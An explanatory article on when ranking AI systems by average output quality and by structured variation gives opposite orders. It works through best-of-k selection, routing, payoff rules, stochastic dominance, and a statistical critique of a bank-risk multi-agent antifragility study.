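# When average output quality and structured variation rank AI systems in opposite orders, and how to choose between them

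## What the two criteria measure

Evaluators usually rank AI systems by giving them all the same tasks, scoring the outputs, and comparing mean scores. They can also rank systems by how output quality varies across kinds of input or repeated attempts, and whether anyone could use that pattern. The system with the best average can rank last on variation, and a system with a mediocre average can be the most valuable if its good outputs occur where someone can find them.

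A system can be one language model or several working together, and its design is called its architecture. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five architectures. One was a single agent, meaning a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as web search. The other four were teams of agents. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system merges their results. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the work. In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages as peers. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and messages between peers. All five architectures had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Earlier comparisons had let these differ, so it was impossible to tell whether a result came from the design or the budget.

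The tasks usually come from a benchmark. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe a benchmark as having four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with a portion held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The metric scores each example, and the leaderboard shows the mean. Output quality is a mean of this kind. It is a short-term measure in the sense that evaluators score the outputs before anyone selects among them and before the system or its builders learn from them.

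A risk report has no answer key, so evaluators use a judge, usually another language model with a scoring guide. Judges are not fully consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output) at zero. About 5% of its verdicts still flipped. Claude Haiku 4.5, on one of the same benchmarks, flipped only 0.13%. With Gemini as judge, the sets of top-ranked models were identical in all ten runs, so a little inconsistency need not spoil an average over hundreds of items. It is a bigger problem when ranking systems by variation, because variation in the judge's verdicts looks just like variation in the system.

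Variation covers any difference in outputs or scores across attempts, inputs or members of a team. Noise is the part that does not repeat and predicts nothing, including random differences in a judge's scores. Structured variation depends on something identifiable, such as the kind of input, so it can be predicted and used. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, contains small examples of both. When its developers reran one judge on the same output, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Across three different judges, the standard deviation was between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the metric. Much of that variation was steady. On faithfulness, for example, one judge averaged 0.898 and another 0.823, and the gap persisted from sample to sample. An evaluator can subtract a steady gap like this one, but can reduce the noise from reruns only by averaging.

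### Two systems, A and B

Suppose system A scores 0.70 on every output, while system B scores 0.90 on half its outputs and 0.40 on the other half, for a mean of 0.65. Someone who takes one output per task and uses it as is should choose A.

Now let the user ask three times and keep the best output. The result depends on why B varies, and the mean of 0.65 gives no clue to that. If good and bad outputs come at random, like coin flips, then all three attempts are bad with probability 1/8. A perfect selector (a selector is whatever picks one output from several: a test suite, a judge, a person) finds a 0.90 in the remaining cases:

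7/8 × 0.90 + 1/8 × 0.40 = 0.8375

B now clearly scores higher, though neither system has changed. If the worst of the three counts, as it might when all three are used and the weakest causes the damage, the fractions swap and B averages 1/8 × 0.90 + 7/8 × 0.40 = 0.4625.

Suppose instead that half the inputs are contracts, on which B always scores 0.90, and half are balance sheets, on which it always scores 0.40. Asking B three times no longer helps, because all three answers to a given input get the same score, and the average stays at 0.65. But the user can tell the two kinds of input apart and send the contracts to B and the balance sheets to A, which raises the average to 1/2 × 0.90 + 1/2 × 0.70 = 0.80.

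| How the user gets value | A alone | With B, if B varies at random | With B, if B varies by kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, used as it comes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Best of three | 0.70 | 0.8375 | 0.65 |
| Worst of three | 0.70 | 0.4625 | 0.65 |
| Each input goes to the better system | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each row is a payoff rule, a rule that turns outputs into value for the user. (The random B adds nothing in the bottom row because the user has no sign to sort by, and so sends everything to A.)

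In the table, B's variation improves results only when a selector or sorting rule makes use of it. Without either, B scores 0.65, below A's 0.70. A poor selector or sorting rule also gives a result below A's. If the user sorts each kind of input correctly a share r of the time, A and B together average 0.55 + 0.25r, which exceeds 0.70 only when r is above 0.6. Sorting by coin flip gives 0.675, so that user would do better using A alone.

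The two versions of B have the same mean and the same total variance, 0.0625. They differ in where the variance sits. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores like this:

total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

All the variance is in the last term for the random B, and across questions for the B that is good at contracts. Wang calls both terms noise ("data noise" and "prediction noise"), which makes sense for testing whether a gap between two benchmark scores would persist with a new set of questions and answers. Someone who wants to sort inputs would look for structure in the variance across questions, although part of that variance only reflects that some questions are hard for every system.

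### How much structure people can use

A router is a program that picks a model for each input. Chen (2026) points out in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that a router commits to a model before seeing any response, while a choice in hindsight, such as a selector's, comes after several responses are in. Suppose ten models each answer a question correctly 10% of the time, independently of one another. No router can be right more than 10% of the time, but a perfect selector would be right 65% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the ten answers is correct.

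Real gains from sorting tend to be smaller than the ten points in the example. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a case similar to the contracts and balance sheets. Picking the best configuration separately for each of four benchmarks gives a weighted score of 0.796, against 0.776 for the best single configuration. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes averages from a larger comparison. The best single model scored 68.01 and the best router 71.94. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight gave 73.10, and a perfect choice on every question gave 91.64. Knowing which dataset a question comes from therefore adds about five points, and most of the remaining gap depends on knowing more about the individual question.

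Most of that remaining distance doesn't seem to be luck. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations ended 10.6 to 29.4 points below the perfect choice. On one benchmark they replaced single answers with the majority verdict from ten samples, which should remove most of the luck, and about 93% of the gap remained. They suggest that routers learn which models are good overall but little about which model is good on a particular question. This variation doesn't fit a simple definition neatly. It repeats, so it isn't noise, but it is no more useful than noise to a router until someone finds the feature of the question that predicts it.

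Differences between architectures look easier to exploit, because they seem large and predictable enough to make it worthwhile to sort tasks by architecture. Kim and colleagues measured changes relative to a single agent that ranged from +80.8% (financial reasoning with a centralised team) to −70.0% (sequential planning with an independent team). Their statistical model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations.

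### Rank inversion

Rank inversion occurs when two criteria put the same systems in different orders, partly or wholly reversed. A and B invert when the user moves from one output to the best of three random ones. With more than two systems it helps to have a number for how far two orders agree, and the usual one is the Spearman rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the n systems under each criterion, take the difference d between each system's two ranks, and compute

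ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one exactly reverses the other, and near 0 when there is little linear relationship between the two sets of ranks. The formula holds only when there are no ties. If systems tie, each gets the average of the places they share, and the rank correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the resulting ranks.

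The coefficient summarizes the whole list, so it can mislead someone who cares about which system comes first. Suppose that of five systems, the best on quality drops to last on variation, while the other four keep their order and each move up a place. The differences are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. Moving one system is enough to make the rankings look unrelated. A high coefficient can also hide large moves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for flattery and other undesirable habits in conversation, reports a correlation of 0.73 between rankings of 15 models on a conversation's opening turn and on its later turns. Between those two rankings, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th.

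### Quality under stress and variation under stress

Stress means deliberately worsening the input or the conditions. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) stressed requests for bank risk assessments in four ways: they added contradictory claims, piled on caveats and ratios, made references ambiguous, and mixed in out-of-date figures. These tests yield three quantities that people often confuse. Quality under normal conditions is the average score on clean inputs. Quality under stress is the average score on the worsened inputs. Variation under stress is how widely, and in what pattern, those scores spread around their average.

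The word "robustness" usually refers to the two averages. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute it as accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. This ratio does not measure spread. They measure consistency across repeated runs under the same conditions separately, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of quality. In their tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, even where the larger ones were more capable. They count inconsistency as a fault, as an aviation engineer would, but someone with a good selector might not.

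Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured average quality and spread on the same tasks. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They ran each of 15 models ten times on each instruction and recorded the mean score, the 90th percentile (a best-case figure they call aptitude), and the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles (unreliability). When models received the instruction in pieces rather than all at once, the mean fell by 39% and aptitude by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still produce good answers, but it was much harder to predict which run would produce one. This is close to the random version of B, and a selector might be able to pick out the good answers.

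Newer models have the same trouble with split instructions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that eight models averaged 91.73% when a task came in a single message and 55.43% when it came over several turns. Their breakdown by type of task looks more like the other version of B. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% on writing code and from 94% to 43% on database queries. Its overall average under stress works out to about 63%, which doesn't match its performance on either kind of task. The average alone would lead a user to distrust the model in every long conversation, even though they could let it write code turn by turn and put each database request into one complete message.

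de la Chica and colleagues rank architectures by a measure of variation under stress, and they are careful to keep it apart from quality. Variation of this kind is useful, they write, only if some mechanism can learn from it, such as a router or a memory that the system updates. Without one, the system may stay as brittle as its stressed average suggests.

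## A study in which the two rankings disagree

In a May 2026 bank-risk study from Santander AI Lab, de la Chica and colleagues tested an ensemble in which several analysts work separately and another agent merges their reports. Of the architectures tested, the ensemble had the best average quality on clean prompts and the worst on stressed ones, but it ranked first on the distributional Jensen gap, the study's measure of variation under stress. The researchers, who call their framework CAFE, interpret a large gap as a sign that a system could later learn from stress. They don't claim that any of the systems improved.

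### Antifragility

The measure borrows from the idea of antifragility. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012; journal version 2013), Taleb and Douady call a system fragile if it suffers from variability in its environment beyond some threshold, and antifragile if it benefits. One of their examples is a government that expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. The budget is fragile because if unemployment swings between 8% and 10% but still averages 9%, the deficit averages 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than expected.

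This cost is a Jensen gap, the difference between the average of a function over varying inputs and the function at the average input. For a payoff f and swings of size λ around x, it is

[f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

The gap is positive where f is convex (curves upward) and negative where f is concave, as the budget balance is. For antifragility, Taleb and Douady require both a positive gap and robustness against heavy losses, because a system could gain from most swings and be ruined by a large one. They conclude that measuring antifragility takes at least two figures. *Working with Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2023) sets the same two conditions for medical treatment, where an uneven schedule of doses can work better than an even one. In AI safety, *Position* (2025) uses "antifragile" for systems whose capacity to adapt grows with each new stressor.

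### The experiment

The task was to assess a bank's systemic risk from indicators such as capital, liquidity and bad loans. The researchers generated 50 clean prompts and ten stressed versions of each, 500 in all. Every stressed version mixed the four kinds of stress described earlier, with the strength of each drawn from a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.20. The average strength was 0.40 for conflict (contradictory claims), 0.58 for load (extra caveats and ratios), 0.32 for ambiguity and 0.46 for drift (outdated figures). One clean prompt describes Banco Norte, a Spanish retail bank with a core capital ratio of 10.8%. In one of its stressed versions, an internal note describes the bank's capital as both comfortably above target and below the level that triggers a recovery plan.

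Five architectures each answered every prompt once. The flat architecture is a single agent that makes one model call. The hierarchical architecture has four specialists (credit, market, liquidity and operational risk) and a final synthesis, for five calls. In the debate architecture, an optimist and a pessimist argue and an arbitrator decides, for three calls. The meta-adaptive architecture starts as a debate, but a controller can require a stricter synthesis when the answer loses coherence or drifts, for four or more calls. The ensemble has three independent analysts and a consensus builder, for four calls. The computing budgets therefore differed, whereas Kim and colleagues kept them equal in their comparison.

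An automatic judge read each prompt and answer, then scored the answer from 0 to 1 on coherence, novel inference (new conclusions that the prompt supports), contradiction resolution and structural preservation. Output quality is the average of these four scores.

### From judge scores to reconstructed stress

Before computing its gap, CAFE estimates in two steps how much stress each architecture seems to have experienced on each prompt. It does not compute the gap directly from quality.

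In the first step, the researchers fit a response surface, a formula that predicts a judge score from the strengths of the four stressors. They do this separately for each architecture and each of the four scores. With xᵢ for the strength of stressor i minus ½, the formula is

predicted score = θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ αᵢxᵢ² + Σ γᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + δ₁₂x₁x₂² + δ₃₄x₃x₄²

The θᵢ terms describe how much each stressor lowers or raises the score, the αᵢ terms describe whether its effect speeds up or levels off, and the γᵢⱼ terms describe how pairs of stressors interact. The last two terms let conflict change the effect of load and ambiguity change the effect of drift.

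The second step runs the formula backwards. For each answer, a program looks for the stress strengths x that best explain the four scores the judge actually gave, without straying far from the strengths x₀ that the researchers designed into the prompt. It minimises

(distance between actual scores and predicted scores at x)² + 0.05 × (distance between x and x₀)²

de la Chica and colleagues call the result "observed effective stress", although they stress that it is a reconstruction and that no one measures it directly. If an answer scores worse than the formula predicts, the reconstructed stress is usually higher than the designed stress. If it scores better, the reconstructed stress is usually lower.

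The gap then compares the spread of reconstructed stress with the spread of designed stress. Its general definition allows any convex function φ, and measures dispersion as the average of φ(x) minus φ at the average x. The experiment uses the squared length, φ(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄². With that choice the dispersion is simply the sum of the four variances, and so

Jensen gap = total variance of reconstructed stress − total variance of designed stress

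The authors call an architecture "antifragility-compatible" if its gap is above 0.01, fragile if it is below −0.01, and resilient in between.

CAFE's measure differs from antifragility as Taleb and Douady define it. In their definition, the convex function is the system's own payoff, and a positive gap means the system gains from variability. In CAFE, the evaluator picks the convex function and applies it to stress. A positive gap then means reconstructed stress is more spread out than designed stress, which could be true of a system that gains nothing.

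### The results

All five architectures lost about a third of their quality under stress.

| Architecture | Clean quality | Stressed quality | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.8309 | 0.5663 | 31.8% |
| Hierarchical | 0.8139 | 0.5473 | 32.8% |
| Debate | 0.8339 | 0.5527 | 33.7% |
| Meta-adaptive | 0.8206 | 0.5532 | 32.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.8400 | 0.5426 | 35.4% |

All five also had gaps well above 0.01.

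| Architecture | Variance of designed stress | Variance of reconstructed stress | Jensen gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.1861 | 0.2648 | 0.0787 | 0.0661 to 0.0935 |
| Hierarchical | 0.1861 | 0.2728 | 0.0867 | 0.0719 to 0.1014 |
| Debate | 0.1861 | 0.2641 | 0.0780 | 0.0647 to 0.0927 |
| Meta-adaptive | 0.1866 | 0.2675 | 0.0809 | 0.0667 to 0.0956 |
| Ensemble | 0.1861 | 0.2836 | 0.0975 | 0.0822 to 0.1146 |

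(The meta-adaptive figure for designed stress differs slightly because two of its answers are missing.)

The variance of designed stress seems to include the 50 clean prompts, counted as points with no stress. The published means and standard deviations of the stressors imply a variance of about 0.130 for the stressed prompts alone and about 0.186 with the clean ones included. In that case, more than a third of the total comes from the distance between clean and stressed prompts. Some of the gap may also come from that distance, but the tables don't show how much.

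### The case for the gap

Suppose two systems each lose a third of their quality under stress. The first gives equally mediocre answers whatever is wrong with the prompt. The second goes wrong in one way when the prompt contradicts itself and in another when the figures are out of date. Their averages are the same, but only the second system's errors follow a pattern that a router or a memory could learn from. de la Chica and colleagues want to find systems of the second kind before anyone builds the learning mechanism, and they propose the gap as a test. On this reading, the ensemble's poor stressed average and its large gap are compatible, because the average describes its current answers and the gap describes what a later mechanism might use.

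The authors also break the spread down by stressor, and the pattern partly fits the systems' designs. The debate, which is built on disagreement, has its largest spread on conflict, where the standard deviation of reconstructed stress exceeds that of designed stress by 0.060. The meta-adaptive system, whose controller monitors drift, has its largest spread on drift (0.058). The authors suggest sending contradictory prompts to a debate and outdated ones to a system that checks dates.

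But these differences are small. The hierarchical system and the ensemble come within 0.004 of the debate on conflict, and the debate comes within 0.004 of the meta-adaptive system on drift. The single agent's gap is slightly larger than the debate's and about 81% of the ensemble's, so most of the gap seems to depend little on how the agents are organised.

Even by the authors' account, a larger gap isn't always better. They expect it might shrink after successful learning, because the system would absorb stress more smoothly. The ranking can therefore apply only to systems that have not yet adapted.

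### Recalculating the rankings

The paper contains no rank correlations, so those below are Spearman correlations calculated from its published tables. The last column is the share of the 120 possible orderings of five systems that would give a correlation at least as far from zero as the one shown.

| The gap's ranking compared with | ρ | Orderings at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed quality | −0.7 | 23% |
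| Clean quality | 0 | 100% |
| Prediction error of the response surface | 0.9 | 8% |

The gap and stressed quality rank the systems in opposite orders. Clean quality and the gap both rank the ensemble first. They differ mainly on the debate system, which is second on clean quality and last on the gap, and the hierarchical system, which is last on clean quality and second on the gap.

Five systems are too few to settle any of these relationships, and some of the ranks depend on tiny differences. The meta-adaptive system beats the debate on stressed quality by 0.0005, and the flat system beats the debate on the gap by 0.0007. If both pairs swapped places, gap and stressed quality would rank the systems in exactly opposite orders, a correlation of −1. The ensemble's lead over the debate on clean quality is also fragile, at 0.006 on 50 prompts. If scores varied across prompts with a standard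 deviation of only 0.05, the standard error of each average would be 0.007.

### How reconstruction error widens the gap

The prediction error in the table is the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance between the judge's scores and those the response surface predicts. It ranges from 0.104 for the flat system to 0.129 for the ensemble. This error has a correlation of 0.9 with the gap, which might be a coincidence, though the reconstruction gives a reason to expect it.

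If the judge's scores for an answer exactly match what the surface predicts at the designed stress, both terms of the minimisation are zero there, and the reconstruction returns the designed stress unchanged. If this happened for every answer, the gap would be zero. Reconstructed stress therefore differs from designed stress only where the scores differ from the prediction. That difference may reflect something real about how the architecture handles a certain prompt, but it may also come from chance variation in that one answer, a quirk of the judge, or a formula too simple for the true pattern.

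A made-up example with one stressor and one score shows the size of the effect. Suppose the predicted score falls in a straight line by 0.6 as stress goes from 0 to 1, and is 0.60 at the designed stress of 0.50. If the judge gives 0.50, the reconstructed stress is 0.67, and if the judge gives 0.70, it is 0.33. The average is still 0.50, but the spread has grown. If the judge's scores scatter at random around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance of reconstructed stress exceeds that of designed stress by about 0.028. With a standard deviation of 0.13, close to the ensemble's error, the excess is about 0.047. Noise alone therefore produces a positive gap in this example, and more noise produces a larger one. These figures can't be compared directly with the published gaps, which involve four stressors, four scores and limits on the range.

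Statisticians know the problem from other settings. *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (2018) derives the bias from treating the distribution of noisy measurements as the distribution of the true values, and offers two corrections. *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (2025) includes an example that estimates how marketing e-mails affect different groups of customers. The raw estimates are too spread out, while a standard method of shrinking them towards each other makes them too similar.

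The formal definition of CAFE might avoid much of this bias, because it applies the gap to a smooth map from designed to reconstructed stress, and fitting such a map would average out a lot of random error. But de la Chica and colleagues say that in their experiment they compute the gap from the reconstructed values themselves, which keeps the error in. Computing the gap both ways would be an easy check for the bias.

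It would also help to have several answers to each prompt. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from a model answering the same question differently usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. With one answer per prompt, CAFE can't tell a steady weakness from a bad draw. (Ways to separate the two come later.)

### Variation that the stressors do explain

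If structured variation means variation that depends on something identifiable, the response surface is a more natural place to look for it than the gap. The surface captures the part of the scores that the four stressors predict, while the gap grows with the rest. On average, the surface explains 45% to 49% of the variance in the judge's scores, with the ensemble lowest. It explains the most variance for structural preservation (67% to 72%) and the least for contradiction resolution (24% to 35%).

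The published fit statistics also allow a rough estimate of the explained variance in absolute terms. Averaged over the four scores, it is about 0.015 for the ensemble, between 0.012 and 0.013 for the three other teams, and 0.011 for the single agent. This estimate isn't in the paper either, but it supports part of the paper's conclusion because the ensemble still ranks first. The debate, which ranks last on the gap, ranks second here by a very small margin.

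The rank correlation with stressed quality is again −0.7, but this is not independent confirmation. The surface is fitted to clean and stressed prompts together, so architectures that lose more quality under stress (the ensemble lost the most) tend to have more variance for the stressors to explain.

The published gap has a similar problem because it and output quality both come from the same four judge scores. Suppose a system scores 0.60 on every stressed prompt, and then a change makes its score drop to 0.20 on one prompt in ten. Its average falls to 0.56, and the standard deviation of its scores rises from 0 to 0.12. Unless the stressors predict the drops, the prediction error also rises, and the gap is likely to rise with it. The same few failures would then move the system down one ranking and up the other. The 0.04 fall in average quality is larger than the study's whole range of stressed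 quality, 0.024.

### Overlapping intervals

The confidence intervals for the gaps of the ensemble and the debate overlap between 0.0822 and 0.0927, but the gaps may still differ. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes inferring no difference from overlapping intervals as a common mistake. In its example, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a test of the difference gives P = 0.03.

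The ensemble's gap is 0.0195 larger than the debate's. If we treat the two gaps as independent, the published intervals give a standard error of about 0.0109 for this difference. The difference is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

But both architectures answered the same prompts, so the errors in their gaps probably move together and partly cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing average scores on shared questions:

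SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Here, a correlation of only about 0.17 between the errors would bring the difference to the threshold, and a correlation of 0.5 would make it about 2.5 standard errors. In Wang's example of a coding benchmark with 164 questions, comparing the models question by question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 8.

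The difference is less certain for two other reasons. The ensemble and the debate are the extremes of five systems, and anyone who picks the extremes after seeing the results should require a difference of about 2.7 standard errors rather than 1.96. The prompts also come in families of eleven, one clean and ten stressed, with each family about a single bank, and related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

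de la Chica and colleagues obtained their intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the gap on many random resamples of the data. They resampled each architecture separately and mention no grouping by family. They could settle the comparison with the data they already have, by drawing whole families, computing all five gaps on each draw, and looking at the differences.

Resampling can't remove the bias from reconstruction error, though. Each resample is drawn from the same overspread reconstructions, so each gives an inflated gap. All five intervals could lie above zero even if the judge's scores differed from the response surface only by random scatter.

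### One domain, one judge and no learning

The authors tested only bank-risk prompts, and they expect that stress might have different effects in medicine, law or software. They also don't name the language model the agents ran on, so readers can't easily tell whether another model would give the same order.

The judge is deterministic, so rescoring an answer would add no noise, but its scores can still be consistently wrong. It deducts points for ignoring contradictions, outdated figures and overload, and a clean prompt gives agents few chances to make those mistakes. It also receives the same confusing prompt as the agents. Some of the one-third drop in quality may therefore come from the scoring rather than the answers. de la Chica and colleagues suggest comparing the judge with human graders and other automatic judges.

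No part of any system learned from the reconstructed stress. The authors leave it to later work to add routers and memories that would use it, and to test whether the ensemble would gain more from them than the single agent would. In this study, the single agent gave the best answers under stress, with one model call instead of four.

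## Start from how the outputs will be used

A bank choosing between the single agent and the ensemble in the Santander study would first have to decide how it will use the reports. If an analyst reads one report and acts on it, average quality matters. If the analyst asks for five reports and keeps the best, neither of the study's rankings helps much, because neither measures how good the best of five would be.

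An evaluator should therefore write down the payoff rule before scoring anything. The rule should cover how many outputs the user requests per task, what happens to them, how much each level of quality is worth, and what the outputs cost. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the scores can often find one that ranks a preferred system first.

### What spread does to value

As in the budget example, the value of spread depends on the shape of the payoff. By Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, a score X and a convex payoff f satisfy

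average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

The sign reverses if f is concave, and the two sides are equal if f is linear.

Under a convex rule, scoring above the mean adds more value than scoring the same amount below it removes, so a system whose scores vary is worth more than a steady one with the same mean. Under a concave rule, the varied system is worth less, and under a linear rule, the two are worth the same.

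A system that always scores 0.65 has the same average as one that scores 0.53 half the time and 0.77 the other half. If value is the square of the score (convex), the steady system is worth 0.4225 on average and the varying one 0.4369. If value is the square root (concave), the steady system is worth 0.806 and the varying one 0.803. If value is the score itself, both are worth 0.65.

The inequality doesn't cover systems with different means, which is the usual case. Suppose A's and B's scores are now normally distributed, A's with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.05, and B's with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.12. Squaring the scores gives averages of 0.4925 for A and 0.4369 for B, so A still wins under this convex rule. B wins only if the rule is much steeper. If every extra 0.1 of quality multiplies the value by a fixed factor, that factor has to exceed about 2.3.

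### One output, used as it comes

When the user takes one output and every extra point of quality is worth the same, the rule is linear and A wins by 0.05. But errors often differ in how much harm they do. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a payoff rule for 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because, for example, information is missing or the premises contradict each other. A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point. A needless refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on the question. To set L, language-model judges compared questions four at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm.

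The rule also shows when a model should answer. If its answer is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, while refusing an answerable question is worth −2. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L)

With L at 10 a model needs to be 73% sure, and with L at 50 it needs to be 94% sure.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of 20 models on the answerable questions, at 75%, but ranked 14th on UtilityAUC, which summarizes the points on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked tenth on accuracy, at 62%, but first on UtilityAUC. It correctly refused 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for Sol. Turning on MiMo V2.5's thinking mode raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60% to 74% but lowered its UtilityAUC from 0.748 to 0.691.

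The estimates of harm may not be the main reason Sol and Gemini switch places. If every question counts equally, the published accuracies imply that Gemini handled 76.8% properly and Sol 68.7%, so Gemini would lead even without those estimates. By this count, Sol would move ahead if more than about 69% of the questions were answerable. A user whose questions nearly all have answers should therefore recompute the ranking with that mix.

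### The best of several outputs

Now let the user request k outputs and keep the best. If F(x) is the probability that one output scores at most x, the probability that k independent outputs all score at most x is F(x)ᵏ, and this gives the distribution of the best score. For normally distributed scores the average works out to

expected best of k = mean + cₖ × standard deviation

where cₖ is 0.564 for two outputs, 0.846 for three and 1.539 for ten. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the expected worst of k is the mean minus the same amount.

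| Outputs | A, best | B, best | A, worst | B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.672 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| 10 | 0.777 | 0.835 | 0.623 | 0.465 |

The ranking reverses when the number of outputs increases from two to three. B ranks higher once cₖ exceeds the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations, here 0.05 / 0.07 = 0.714. The same calculation gives the threshold for any two systems with roughly normal scores, provided the one with the lower mean has the larger spread.

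Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, proposed comparing neural-network designs by the expected best of k training runs, because training the same design twice can give different results. Researchers commonly reported only the best model they had trained, without giving the number of attempts. The best score means little without that number, because it tends to rise with more attempts and so favors researchers with more computing power. Bajgar and colleagues recommend the mean or median for someone who can train only one model, and the expected best of k for someone who will train k models and deploy the best.

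You can also estimate the expected best of k outputs without assuming a normal distribution. The estimate is a weighted sum of m scores sorted from worst to best, where the score in position j has weight (j/m)ᵏ − ((j − 1)/m)ᵏ. For the scores 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 and k = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best of two is 0.756, compared with a mean of 0.675. The gain over the mean is smaller with an imperfect selector. In the normal case, it is proportional to the correlation between the selector's scores and true quality, so B would need a correlation of about 0.84 to win with three outputs.

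*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the expected best of several independent draws from one distribution exceeds the mean whenever the draws have any variance. Noisy measurement alone can create that variance, so someone who tests one system ten times and reports the top score will overstate its typical performance even if every output was equally good. The expected best of k outputs is a fair criterion only if the user will actually take k outputs and keep the best, and if the outputs themselves vary in quality.

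### Bars to clear

Some uses have a pass mark, and how far an output falls above or below it makes no difference. For example, a checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. The criterion for these uses is the share of outputs that pass.

With the bar at 0.85, A passes 0.13% of the time and B 4.8%, because the bar is three standard deviations above A's mean and only 1.67 above B's. With the bar at 0.60, A passes 97.7% of the time and B 66%. The two systems pass equally often when the bar is about 0.736, and B is the better choice for any higher bar.

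A pass-fail payoff is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine whether spread helps. For normally distributed scores, more spread raises the pass rate if the pass mark is above the system's mean score and lowers it if the pass mark is below.

If every output must be acceptable, small differences in the pass rate compound. For example, if all ten parts of a report must score at least 0.60 and the parts are independent, A produces an acceptable report 79% of the time and B 1.6% of the time. A user would choose A for this task even if B had a somewhat higher mean.

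### When the order cannot flip

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need to know the exact payoff rule. A has first-order stochastic dominance over B if, for every score x, A is at least as likely as B to score above x:

F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x

A then wins or ties under every rule in which a higher score is never worth less than a lower one. The same holds for the best or worst of k independent outputs. Raising both sides of the inequality to the power k preserves it, so A's best output is at least as likely to score above any given level. The probability that all k outputs score above x is (1 − F(x))ᵏ, which is also at least as large for A.

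The benefit of choosing the best of several attempts depends on how independent the attempts are. Suppose A scores 0.91 on every contract and 0.41 on every balance sheet, with equal numbers of each, while B scores 0.90 or 0.40 with equal probability on each attempt, whatever the document. A dominates B on single outputs, but repeated attempts don't improve A's results, so on the best of three A averages 0.66 and B averages 0.8375. B can also be useful to someone who can sort inputs by type, because it may still be better than A on one type.

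Normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither of the bell-curve systems dominates the other in this sense. A does have second-order stochastic dominance over B, a weaker condition that compares the areas under the two curves:

∫ F_A(t) dt ≤ ∫ F_B(t) dt, integrating up to x, for every x

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that this covers everyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk, meaning their payoff is increasing and concave. All such users should take a single output from A. Someone who keeps the best of three outputs isn't in this group and should take B.

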